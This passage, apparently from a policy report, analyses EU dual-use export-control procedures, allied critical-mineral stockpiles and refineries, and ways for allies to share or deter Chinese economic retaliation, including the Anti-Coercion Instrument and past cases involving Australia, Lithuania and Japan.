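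In April 2025 the Commission recommended a voluntary system for coordinating these lists, as EU Reporter's *EU bolsters economic security with new recommendation on export controls* (2025) explains. The additions to the common list that November were a more important change, because no international regime had approved some of them. Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius (2026), in *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026*, explain how the Commission got round the Russian veto:

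1. EU law lets the Commission update the list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted, including commitments within the control regimes.
2. Russia had blocked several new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but EU members supported them.
3. On 23 May 2025 the members unanimously endorsed these controls, according to ChemRadar's *Update to the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items*.
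4. The Commission treated the endorsement as a commitment and added the items in a separate "500 series".

Lawyers call this "Wassenaar minus one". The law gives the Commission little freedom to act alone, but this clever reading of it seems to have become routine. A second update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* lists the additions, which include equipment for EUV lithography and its masks, for cleaning single wafers, and for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals used in advanced chips.

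The procedure gives buyers a lot of warning. The Commission announced the second update on 14 September, and The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) that the Council and the European Parliament then had two months to examine it. Chinese customers therefore had 67 days to order anything that no national list already covered. The EU could shorten this period for urgent cases, or members could introduce temporary national controls on the day of the announcement.

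The Commission's power to update the list was also due to expire in September 2026. In July, the European Commission's *Delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026) called for a tacit five-year extension, noting that the Commission had used the power seven times. The Commission issued another update in September, so the extension appears to have gone through.

A larger reform is possible but uncertain. The European Commission has begun a general evaluation of the law, and its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* invited comments until 15 October 2026. Ghebregergis and colleagues think the evaluation could lead to a faster procedure that does not depend on the old regimes. In 2023 CEPA, a Washington think tank, recommended going further by adopting a parliamentary committee's proposal for a European export control agency. Member states would probably resist an agency because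 national security remains their responsibility under the EU treaties. CSIS's *Unveiling the European Union’s Major Economic Security Update* describes the EU's newer economic security strategy as a coordination effort rather than a legal text.

Under the common list, Beijing can no longer free a listed machine from the licence requirement by persuading the Dutch government to repeal its national rule, because the EU requirement would remain. It might still keep new items off the list by winning over one member state, if the Commission continues to rely on unanimous support. Dutch officials also still decide whether to approve a particular sale.

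Through those national decisions, EU members authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024. China was the largest destination, with 25 per cent, or roughly €19 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). Members refused 487 transactions across all destinations. The Commission released these figures in June 2026, about eighteen months after the end of 2024. At that pace, if a member quietly began approving more sales to China in autumn 2026, its partners would not see it in the EU's statistics until mid-2028.

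## Protecting allies from Chinese retaliation

CoCom's members traded too little with the Soviet bloc for Moscow to hurt them much economically. China can do far more damage to a country that joins a control regime, so the allies should decide in advance what to do when Beijing punishes one of them. They can reduce the damage, share the cost or threaten China with a joint response.

### Stockpiles, mines and refineries

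A stockpile protects factories from the first day of a cut-off, and for minor metals it is fairly cheap. At the June 2026 North American price of $2,100 a kilogram, 100 tonnes of dysprosium oxide would cost $210 million. Finding that much is harder, because China refines almost all of the world's dysprosium and rarely licenses enough exports for stockpiling. A government that starts buying during a dispute competes with the factories it wants to protect. Governments also have to store the right product, since a carmaker cannot use dysprosium oxide unless somebody outside China turns it into magnets.

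New mines are the slowest remedy, taking more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production, according to the International Energy Agency. Refineries and magnet plants can open within a few years, and China's share is highest in refining. The table lists some of the main schemes, with the figures that governments and companies initially announced.

| Scheme | Who takes part | Money | Planned result |
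|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Critical Minerals Production Alliance, October 2025 | Canada, with G7 and other partners | C$6.4 billion for 26 investments and other measures | Mines and processing plants over several years |
| US-Australia minerals framework, October 2025 | United States and Australia, with Japan in one project | At least $1 billion from each government within six months | Includes a plant for 100 tonnes of gallium a year |
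| RESourceEU, December 2025 | EU | €3 billion within a year | Joint purchases and a trial stockpile |
| Caremag refinery in France | French and Japanese backers | €216 million | 600 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium oxides a year, starting in late 2026 |
| MP Materials magnet plants | US government and the company | $400 million in shares, plus loans and a guaranteed price | 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, with the larger plant opening in 2028 |
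| Project Vault, February 2026 | US government and American manufacturers | About $12 billion | A mineral reserve for American industry |

These volumes are useful but modest. MP Materials plans to produce about a sixth of the roughly 58,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets that China exported in 2024, and most of its output will probably go to American buyers. New plants also rarely reach full production in their first year. An ally that China punishes in 2027 will still depend mainly on its own stocks, recycling and whatever exports Beijing chooses to license.

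A guaranteed price protects new producers if China floods the market with cheap metal. In 2025 the Pentagon promised MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for two magnet metals, neodymium and praseodymium, for ten years. If the market price falls to $70, the government pays the other $40. The guarantee could become expensive, but without it a refinery might close just before China next cuts off supplies.

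Allies that build separate reserves can also end up competing for the same minerals. If Washington and Brussels both buy the little terbium available outside China, they push up the price and neither gets much more of it. Fehér and Zeneli (2025), in *Recommendations for coordinating US-EU policy*, propose a joint platform that would schedule purchases, finance projects together and test how large the reserves need to be. There is a precedent in oil, where members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports and have agreed to act together in an emergency. A mineral reserve would need a similar rule on who gets how much, or each government would be tempted to keep its own stock when an ally ran short.

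Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is a broader effort to secure every stage of the chip supply chain. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. The Netherlands attended the founding meeting but did not sign at the time. The declaration set no common budget and does not oblige members to help a country that China punishes. Tan points out that Pax Silica focuses on advanced AI but could extend to the simple chips that China withheld in the Nexperia dispute. That would be worthwhile, because *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, which advises Congress, forecasts growing dependence on simple Chinese chips.

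In November 2025 senior EU officials privately told member states that the EU could do little in the near term to make China ease its rare earth controls, according to Bloomberg's *EU Warns It Lacks Near-Term Power to Sway China on Rare Earths* (2025). On 9 December 2026 the European Commission proposed DiversifyEU, which would let it respond to a dangerous dependence with tariffs, quotas or export restrictions before completing a long investigation. China Money Network's *EU Targets China Dependencies With New Trade and Economic Security Package* (2026) reports that the plan would not set fixed diversification requirements for companies. The first targets are permanent magnets and power inverters, according to HuffPost Greece.

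A tariff on Chinese magnets would give other producers a better chance of selling theirs. But if it came before those producers had enough capacity, European carmakers would mostly pay more for the same Chinese magnets.

Japan took about a decade after the 2010 embargo to cut its dependence on China for critical minerals from 90 to 58 per cent, according to the Georgetown political scientist Victor Cha (2022) in *How to Stop Chinese Coercion*. At that pace, a G7 country that now buys 90 per cent of its rare earths from China would need more than nine years to get down to 60 per cent, the limit the G7 has promised to meet by 2030. Governments are spending more now than Japan did then, but the deadline still looks optimistic.

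### Compensation and emergency purchases

Sharing losses from retaliation works like insurance. In the earlier example, an ally left the coalition when it faced a 60 per cent chance of damage worth 5, an expected loss of 3. If four allies split any damage equally and China threatens only this one, its expected loss falls to 0.75 and it stays. If China threatens all four equally, each one's expected loss is still 3, because each also covers part of the others' losses. Insurance therefore helps most when China singles out one country, which is the tactic a country trying to divide the coalition would prefer.

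Governments have already helped producers hit by Chinese trade restrictions in several ways. When China banned Japanese seafood in 2023 over the release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, Tokyo set aside an extra 20.7 billion yen (about $140 million) for its fishing industry. American forces in Japan bought some of the scallops. Taiwan bought more than 20,000 bottles of Lithuanian rum that had been bound for China. Such purchases gain attention and can save a small producer, but they could not make up for a car industry's losses.

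When China cuts off supplies to an ally's companies, lending them the missing goods helps more than compensating them. Compensation can keep a carmaker solvent while its production line is idle, but a loan of magnets from another ally's reserve would keep the line running. Compensation works better for lost exports, because it gives the seller time to find other customers.

The EU was preparing a "solidarity instrument" in 2026 to support companies that moved away from Chinese suppliers and to cushion them against retaliation. *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China* (Chen, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the instrument would need funding while member states were already haggling over the next long-term budget. Chinese experts told Chen that the instrument looked protectionist, and that real solidarity would mean giving businesses a stable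 environment for trade with China. They have a point about stability, though China's own licensing has caused much of the uncertainty.

The allies would also have to decide which losses a fund covers. Covering only losses from retaliation against jointly agreed controls would make the fund easier to finance and give governments a reason to consult each other before acting.

### Who took Micron's customers

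Allies can also agree that their companies won't take over sales from a company that China punishes. According to the *Financial Times*, the White House asked the South Korean government in April 2023 to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to fill the gap if China's cybersecurity review of Micron led to a ban on its chips. After Beijing imposed a partial ban in May, a South Korean deputy trade minister said the two companies would judge for themselves how to respond.

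The request came when memory prices had collapsed and SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division were each losing trillions of won a quarter. The two companies also had more to fear from Beijing than Micron did. In 2022 their factories in China made about 12 per cent of the world's DRAM and 19 per cent of its NAND flash storage chips, according to figures cited in Matthew Pottinger's *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*. Washington asked them to forgo orders and risk those factories, and publicly offered nothing in return.

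Nobody can say exactly how many of Micron's orders Samsung and SK Hynix took over. Micron's server chip business in China did not recover, and in October 2025 Reuters reported that the company planned to stop supplying data centres there. Chinese memory makers also benefited. If Samsung and SK Hynix had held back, some of Micron's orders would have gone to the Chinese companies YMTC and CXMT, an outcome Washington wanted even less.

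The ban still hurt Micron less than a cut-off of materials would have. Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so if Samsung sends more of its output to China, its customers elsewhere need other suppliers, and Micron can sell to them. Part of the effect of boycotting a standard product is therefore only to change who sells to whom. A carmaker that can't get magnets can't make up for the loss by finding other customers.

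An agreement not to take a banned company's sales would need a baseline. Suppose Samsung sold 40 units in China before the ban and the market then grew by a fifth. Samsung could sell 48 units without increasing its share, but at 60 it would be taking sales from another company. Governments would have to collect the figures and tell companies to limit their sales, because chipmakers that agreed to do so among themselves could break competition law. The agreement should also expire, or the companies would lose growth for as long as China kept its ban.

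Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, recommends that allies share the costs of chip controls and open their markets to one another. In the Micron case, Washington could have offered Samsung and SK Hynix permanent permission to equip their Chinese plants if they agreed not to take the sales Micron lost in China. It gave them open-ended permission in October 2023 without any public pledge on Micron, and later revoked it.

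### Cha's proposal for collective resilience

Reducing and sharing the damage does not stop China from trying again. Cha therefore proposes "collective resilience", an economic version of NATO's promise that an attack on one member is an attack on all. If China coerced any member for political reasons, all members would restrict exports that China has trouble replacing. The threat is meant to deter coercion so that nobody has to carry it out.

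The proposal relies on China also depending on the countries it targets. In Cha's figures, China accounted for 31.4 per cent of Australia's trade, and Australia for only 3.6 per cent of China's. But Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United States together supplied nearly 30 per cent of China's imports. Adding twelve other countries that Beijing had coerced raised the share to 39 per cent. Cha then looked for individual products on which China was highly dependent. The second and third groups below come from Cha's later testimony to Congress, in *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*.

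| Group | China more than 70% dependent | China more than 90% dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 coerced countries | 406 items, $31.2 billion | 171 items, $9.1 billion |
| 18 coerced countries | Over $46 billion | Over $12 billion |
| G7 and Australia | Almost 400 items, over $37 billion | Almost 160 items, $7.5 billion |

China imported about $2.7 trillion of goods in 2022, so the $37 billion is roughly 1.4 per cent of the total. The value alone is a poor measure of the harm, since rare earths are also a small trade and a shortage of them can stop a car factory. Losing Japanese silver powder, which China needs for solar panels, might cause similar harm. But the list also includes whisky, cultured pearls and grass seed for football pitches, which China could manage without for quite a while.

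Cha points out that Beijing rarely restricts imports it depends on. It spared Australian iron ore in 2020, and Samsung's memory chips when it punished South Korea over a missile defence system. These cases are good evidence that China avoids hurting itself, but weaker evidence that it would believe a Canadian threat to cut off exports over something Beijing had done to Japan.

In chip technology, allies also cannot threaten to withhold EUV machines, because they already do. That leaves mostly older lithography machines, spare parts and servicing, and the MATCH Act would take away much of that too. This is a modest argument for leaving some sales unrestricted, so that allies can still threaten to stop them.

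Cha prefers a group made up of the G7 and Australia, which includes large economies that China cannot easily isolate. But this group leaves out the Netherlands and South Korea, two of the countries most exposed in the chip dispute. They would need to join it or get an explicit promise of protection.

### When would a joint threat deter?

Suppose coercing one ally is worth 4 to China, and four allies can each inflict a loss of 2 in response. If all four act, China loses 8. The threat deters China only if China believes the chance that all four will act is above 50 per cent, because at 50 per cent its expected loss (0.5 × 8 = 4) only equals its gain.

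| Situation | Worth of coercion | Cost if allies act | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four allies | 4 | 8 | Over 50% |
| One ally drops out | 4 | 6 | Over 67% |
| Two allies drop out | 4 | 4 | Cannot deter |
| Four allies with large stockpiles | 2 | 8 | Over 25% |

In the last row, stockpiles make the target less likely to give in, so China gains less from coercion. Reducing the damage therefore also makes the allies' threat to respond more effective.

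A coalition should avoid making every promised response depend on unanimity. If each of the four allies acts only when the other three do, and China judges each one separately, China must think each more than about 84 per cent likely to act before it sees a better than even chance of a response (0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5). If each ally acts regardless of the others, anything above 50 per cent for each is enough.

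### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU already has a law for joint retaliation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which has been in force since December 2023. It defines economic coercion as using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop an act, in a way that interferes with its legitimate sovereign choices. Officials must consider how severe the pressure is, whether it is part of a pattern, and whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern.

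A Chinese ban on Dutch flowers until The Hague relaxed its lithography controls would be a clear case. Delays that officials explained as ordinary licensing checks would be harder to prove. If the flower ban began tomorrow, the procedure would run like this:

1. The Commission examines the measure, normally within four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the member governments in the Council to confirm this by qualified majority, meaning at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population. They have eight weeks, and should normally take no more than ten.
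3. The Commission tells China to stop and offers talks, mediation or international adjudication.
4. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures. A committee of national officials must approve them, again by qualified majority. The Commission normally gives itself up to six months to assess whether countermeasures are justified.
5. The measures normally start within three months of their adoption, which gives China a last chance to back down.

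If each step took its normal maximum, the process would last about 15 months. The Commission can move faster, and in justified cases it can skip the final warning. But the first two steps alone could take six months, and carmakers ran short of Nexperia chips within weeks.

EU law permits a broad range of countermeasures, including tariffs, import and export restrictions, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on services, investment, banking and intellectual property rights. However, they must be proportionate and may not exceed the injury to the EU. This is hard to reconcile with Cha's idea, which depends on threatening a response much larger than the original offence. If China punished a small country by restricting a small amount of trade, EU law would allow only a small response.

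As of early December 2026, the EU appears never to have used the instrument. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 policy paper, attributes this mainly to the order of the steps. The Council has to vote on whether coercion exists before anyone has proposed a countermeasure, so governments that fear later retaliation can stop the process early. The paper examined 27 episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. In each episode, at most seven countries were directly targeted or particularly exposed, and twelve members do not appear in the data.

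Those figures show that the victims always need help, but not that the others would refuse it. The Council never voted on these cases, and most episodes before 2024 came before the law. Some victims may also have preferred a quiet settlement. The EU has often chosen talks, and in October 2026 it obtained more predictable rare earth licences and a promise that China would moderate its exports of hybrid cars.

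The Observatory would let the Commission decide whether coercion exists and leave governments in control of the countermeasures. Also on 9 December, the Commission proposed its own, faster instrument, called readyEU and nicknamed the "kill switch". It would let the Commission restrict trade, investment and access to public contracts unless a qualified majority of governments objected, according to China Money Network. China would then need 15 friendly governments to stop a response, whereas four large enough ones can do so under the present law.

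Member states will probably ask for more control over readyEU, and the European Parliament also has to agree to it. The Anti-Coercion Instrument took two years from proposal to entry into force, so readyEU may not be available before late 2028. Beijing had already threatened to retaliate over the idea in November (Euronews, *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”*, 2026).

### Why a joint threat may fail

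Countries with little at stake have good reason to break their promise. Suppose carrying out the threat would cost Canada far more than helping Lithuania is worth to it. Canada gains by making the promise, because it may prevent a crisis, but if China acts anyway, Canada gains by staying out. Canada might still act so that others will help it next time, but China can reasonably doubt that it will. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, expects Beijing to test such a pact at least once. He also distrusts proposals that depend on "political will", and notes that most Asian countries want good relations with both powers.

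Governments could make the promise more credible by preparing the restrictions in law, publishing what would trigger them and paying into a compensation fund beforehand. The trigger is hard to define because the same measure can be both a trade dispute that the World Trade Organization (WTO) can judge, which Cha would exclude, and coercion for political purposes, which he would include. For example, Beijing called its 2020 tariff on Australian barley an anti-dumping measure, but the tariff followed Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19.

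Retaliation may also escalate. SIPRI warns that answering Chinese export controls in kind could disrupt trade further and harm all sides. Katada (2026), a political scientist, argues that resilience should come from diversification and wider cooperation instead of countermeasures. Both arguments are reasonable, particularly while China can withhold materials that allies cannot replace. But SIPRI also admits that restraint by others might not change Chinese behaviour. It makes sense for allies to build stocks before making large threats, because a country with only a month's supply of magnets is too vulnerable to start a trade conflict.

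Trade law makes it easier for a victim of Chinese coercion to retaliate than for its allies to retaliate on its behalf. WTO rules generally forbid members to single out one country for export bans, though they contain a security exception. To justify retaliation, the EU relies on a principle of international law that lets an injured state suspend some obligations towards the offender. It is unsettled whether other states may do the same. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument avoids the question by protecting only the EU and its members. If China punishes Japan or Australia, the EU can share information and coordinate with them, but it cannot use the instrument to retaliate on their behalf.

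Allies may also fear American coercion as much as Chinese coercion. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, and France called for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Trump withdrew the threat before the EU did so. The instrument covers coercion by any country outside the EU, and the MATCH Act could arguably meet its definition of coercion too, because the act would restrict trade to make the Netherlands change its export rules. Washington would answer that it had a legitimate security concern.

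Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade*, the announcement of an event on Cha's 2026 book, describes both China and the United States as using their dominant positions in trade to coerce others. A pact that punished only Chinese coercion would be hard to defend in European parliaments, but the United States could hardly lead one that also covered its own. The most practical solution may be for European and Asian allies to agree to help each other without depending on Washington, and to let the United States join when it wants to.

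### Help for Australia, Lithuania and Japan

When China restricted Australian barley, coal, wine and other goods from 2020, Australia's partners offered mainly diplomatic support. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that Washington would not leave Australia "alone on the field". No partner restricted its own exports to China in response. Allied producers replaced much of the lost Australian supply, with the United States and Canada selling China more coking coal and Canada and France selling it more barley.

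Australia coped with China's trade restrictions because it could sell most of its coal and barley elsewhere. Winemakers fared worse, since few other markets wanted so much expensive red wine. China lifted the barley tariff in 2023 and the wine tariff in 2024, after relations improved under a new Australian government and Australia agreed to suspend its WTO complaints. Selling to other markets seems to have helped Australia more than its allies did.

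Lithuania received more help. After Taiwan opened a representative office in Vilnius in 2021, Lithuanian exports to China fell 91 per cent, according to Cha. China also pressured companies elsewhere in Europe that used Lithuanian parts. Taiwan announced a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme. The United States offered $600 million in export credit, and the EU approved €130 million in Lithuanian state aid and took China to the WTO.

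Some of this help was slower or smaller than it sounds. Much of the money was credit that businesses first had to find a use for, and the WTO case lapsed in 2025 without a ruling. The German-Baltic Chamber of Commerce warned Lithuania that German-owned factories might close unless relations with China improved. Lithuania still kept the Taiwanese office open. It could do so partly because China had bought only about 1 per cent of its exports, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a country like South Korea.

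Japan's partners helped most with long-term supply, which would not have helped a factory that ran out of metal in the first weeks of the 2010 embargo. After the embargo, a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz financed the Australian producer Lynas, which became the largest supplier of rare earths outside China. The United States and the EU also joined Japan in a WTO case against Chinese export quotas. They won in 2014, and China dropped the quotas the following year.

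During China's dispute with Japan that began in November 2025, Taiwan lifted its last special restrictions on Japanese food, and its president posted photographs of himself eating Japanese seafood. The G7 platform on economic coercion, founded in 2023, lets members exchange information and coordinate but does not commit them to retaliate. By early December 2026 no partner appeared to have threatened China with countermeasures on Japan's behalf. Japan's own preparations since 2010 have protected it better than its partners' support has. Stockpiles, recycling and Australian metal have kept its factories open, though it remains vulnerable on heavy rare earths.
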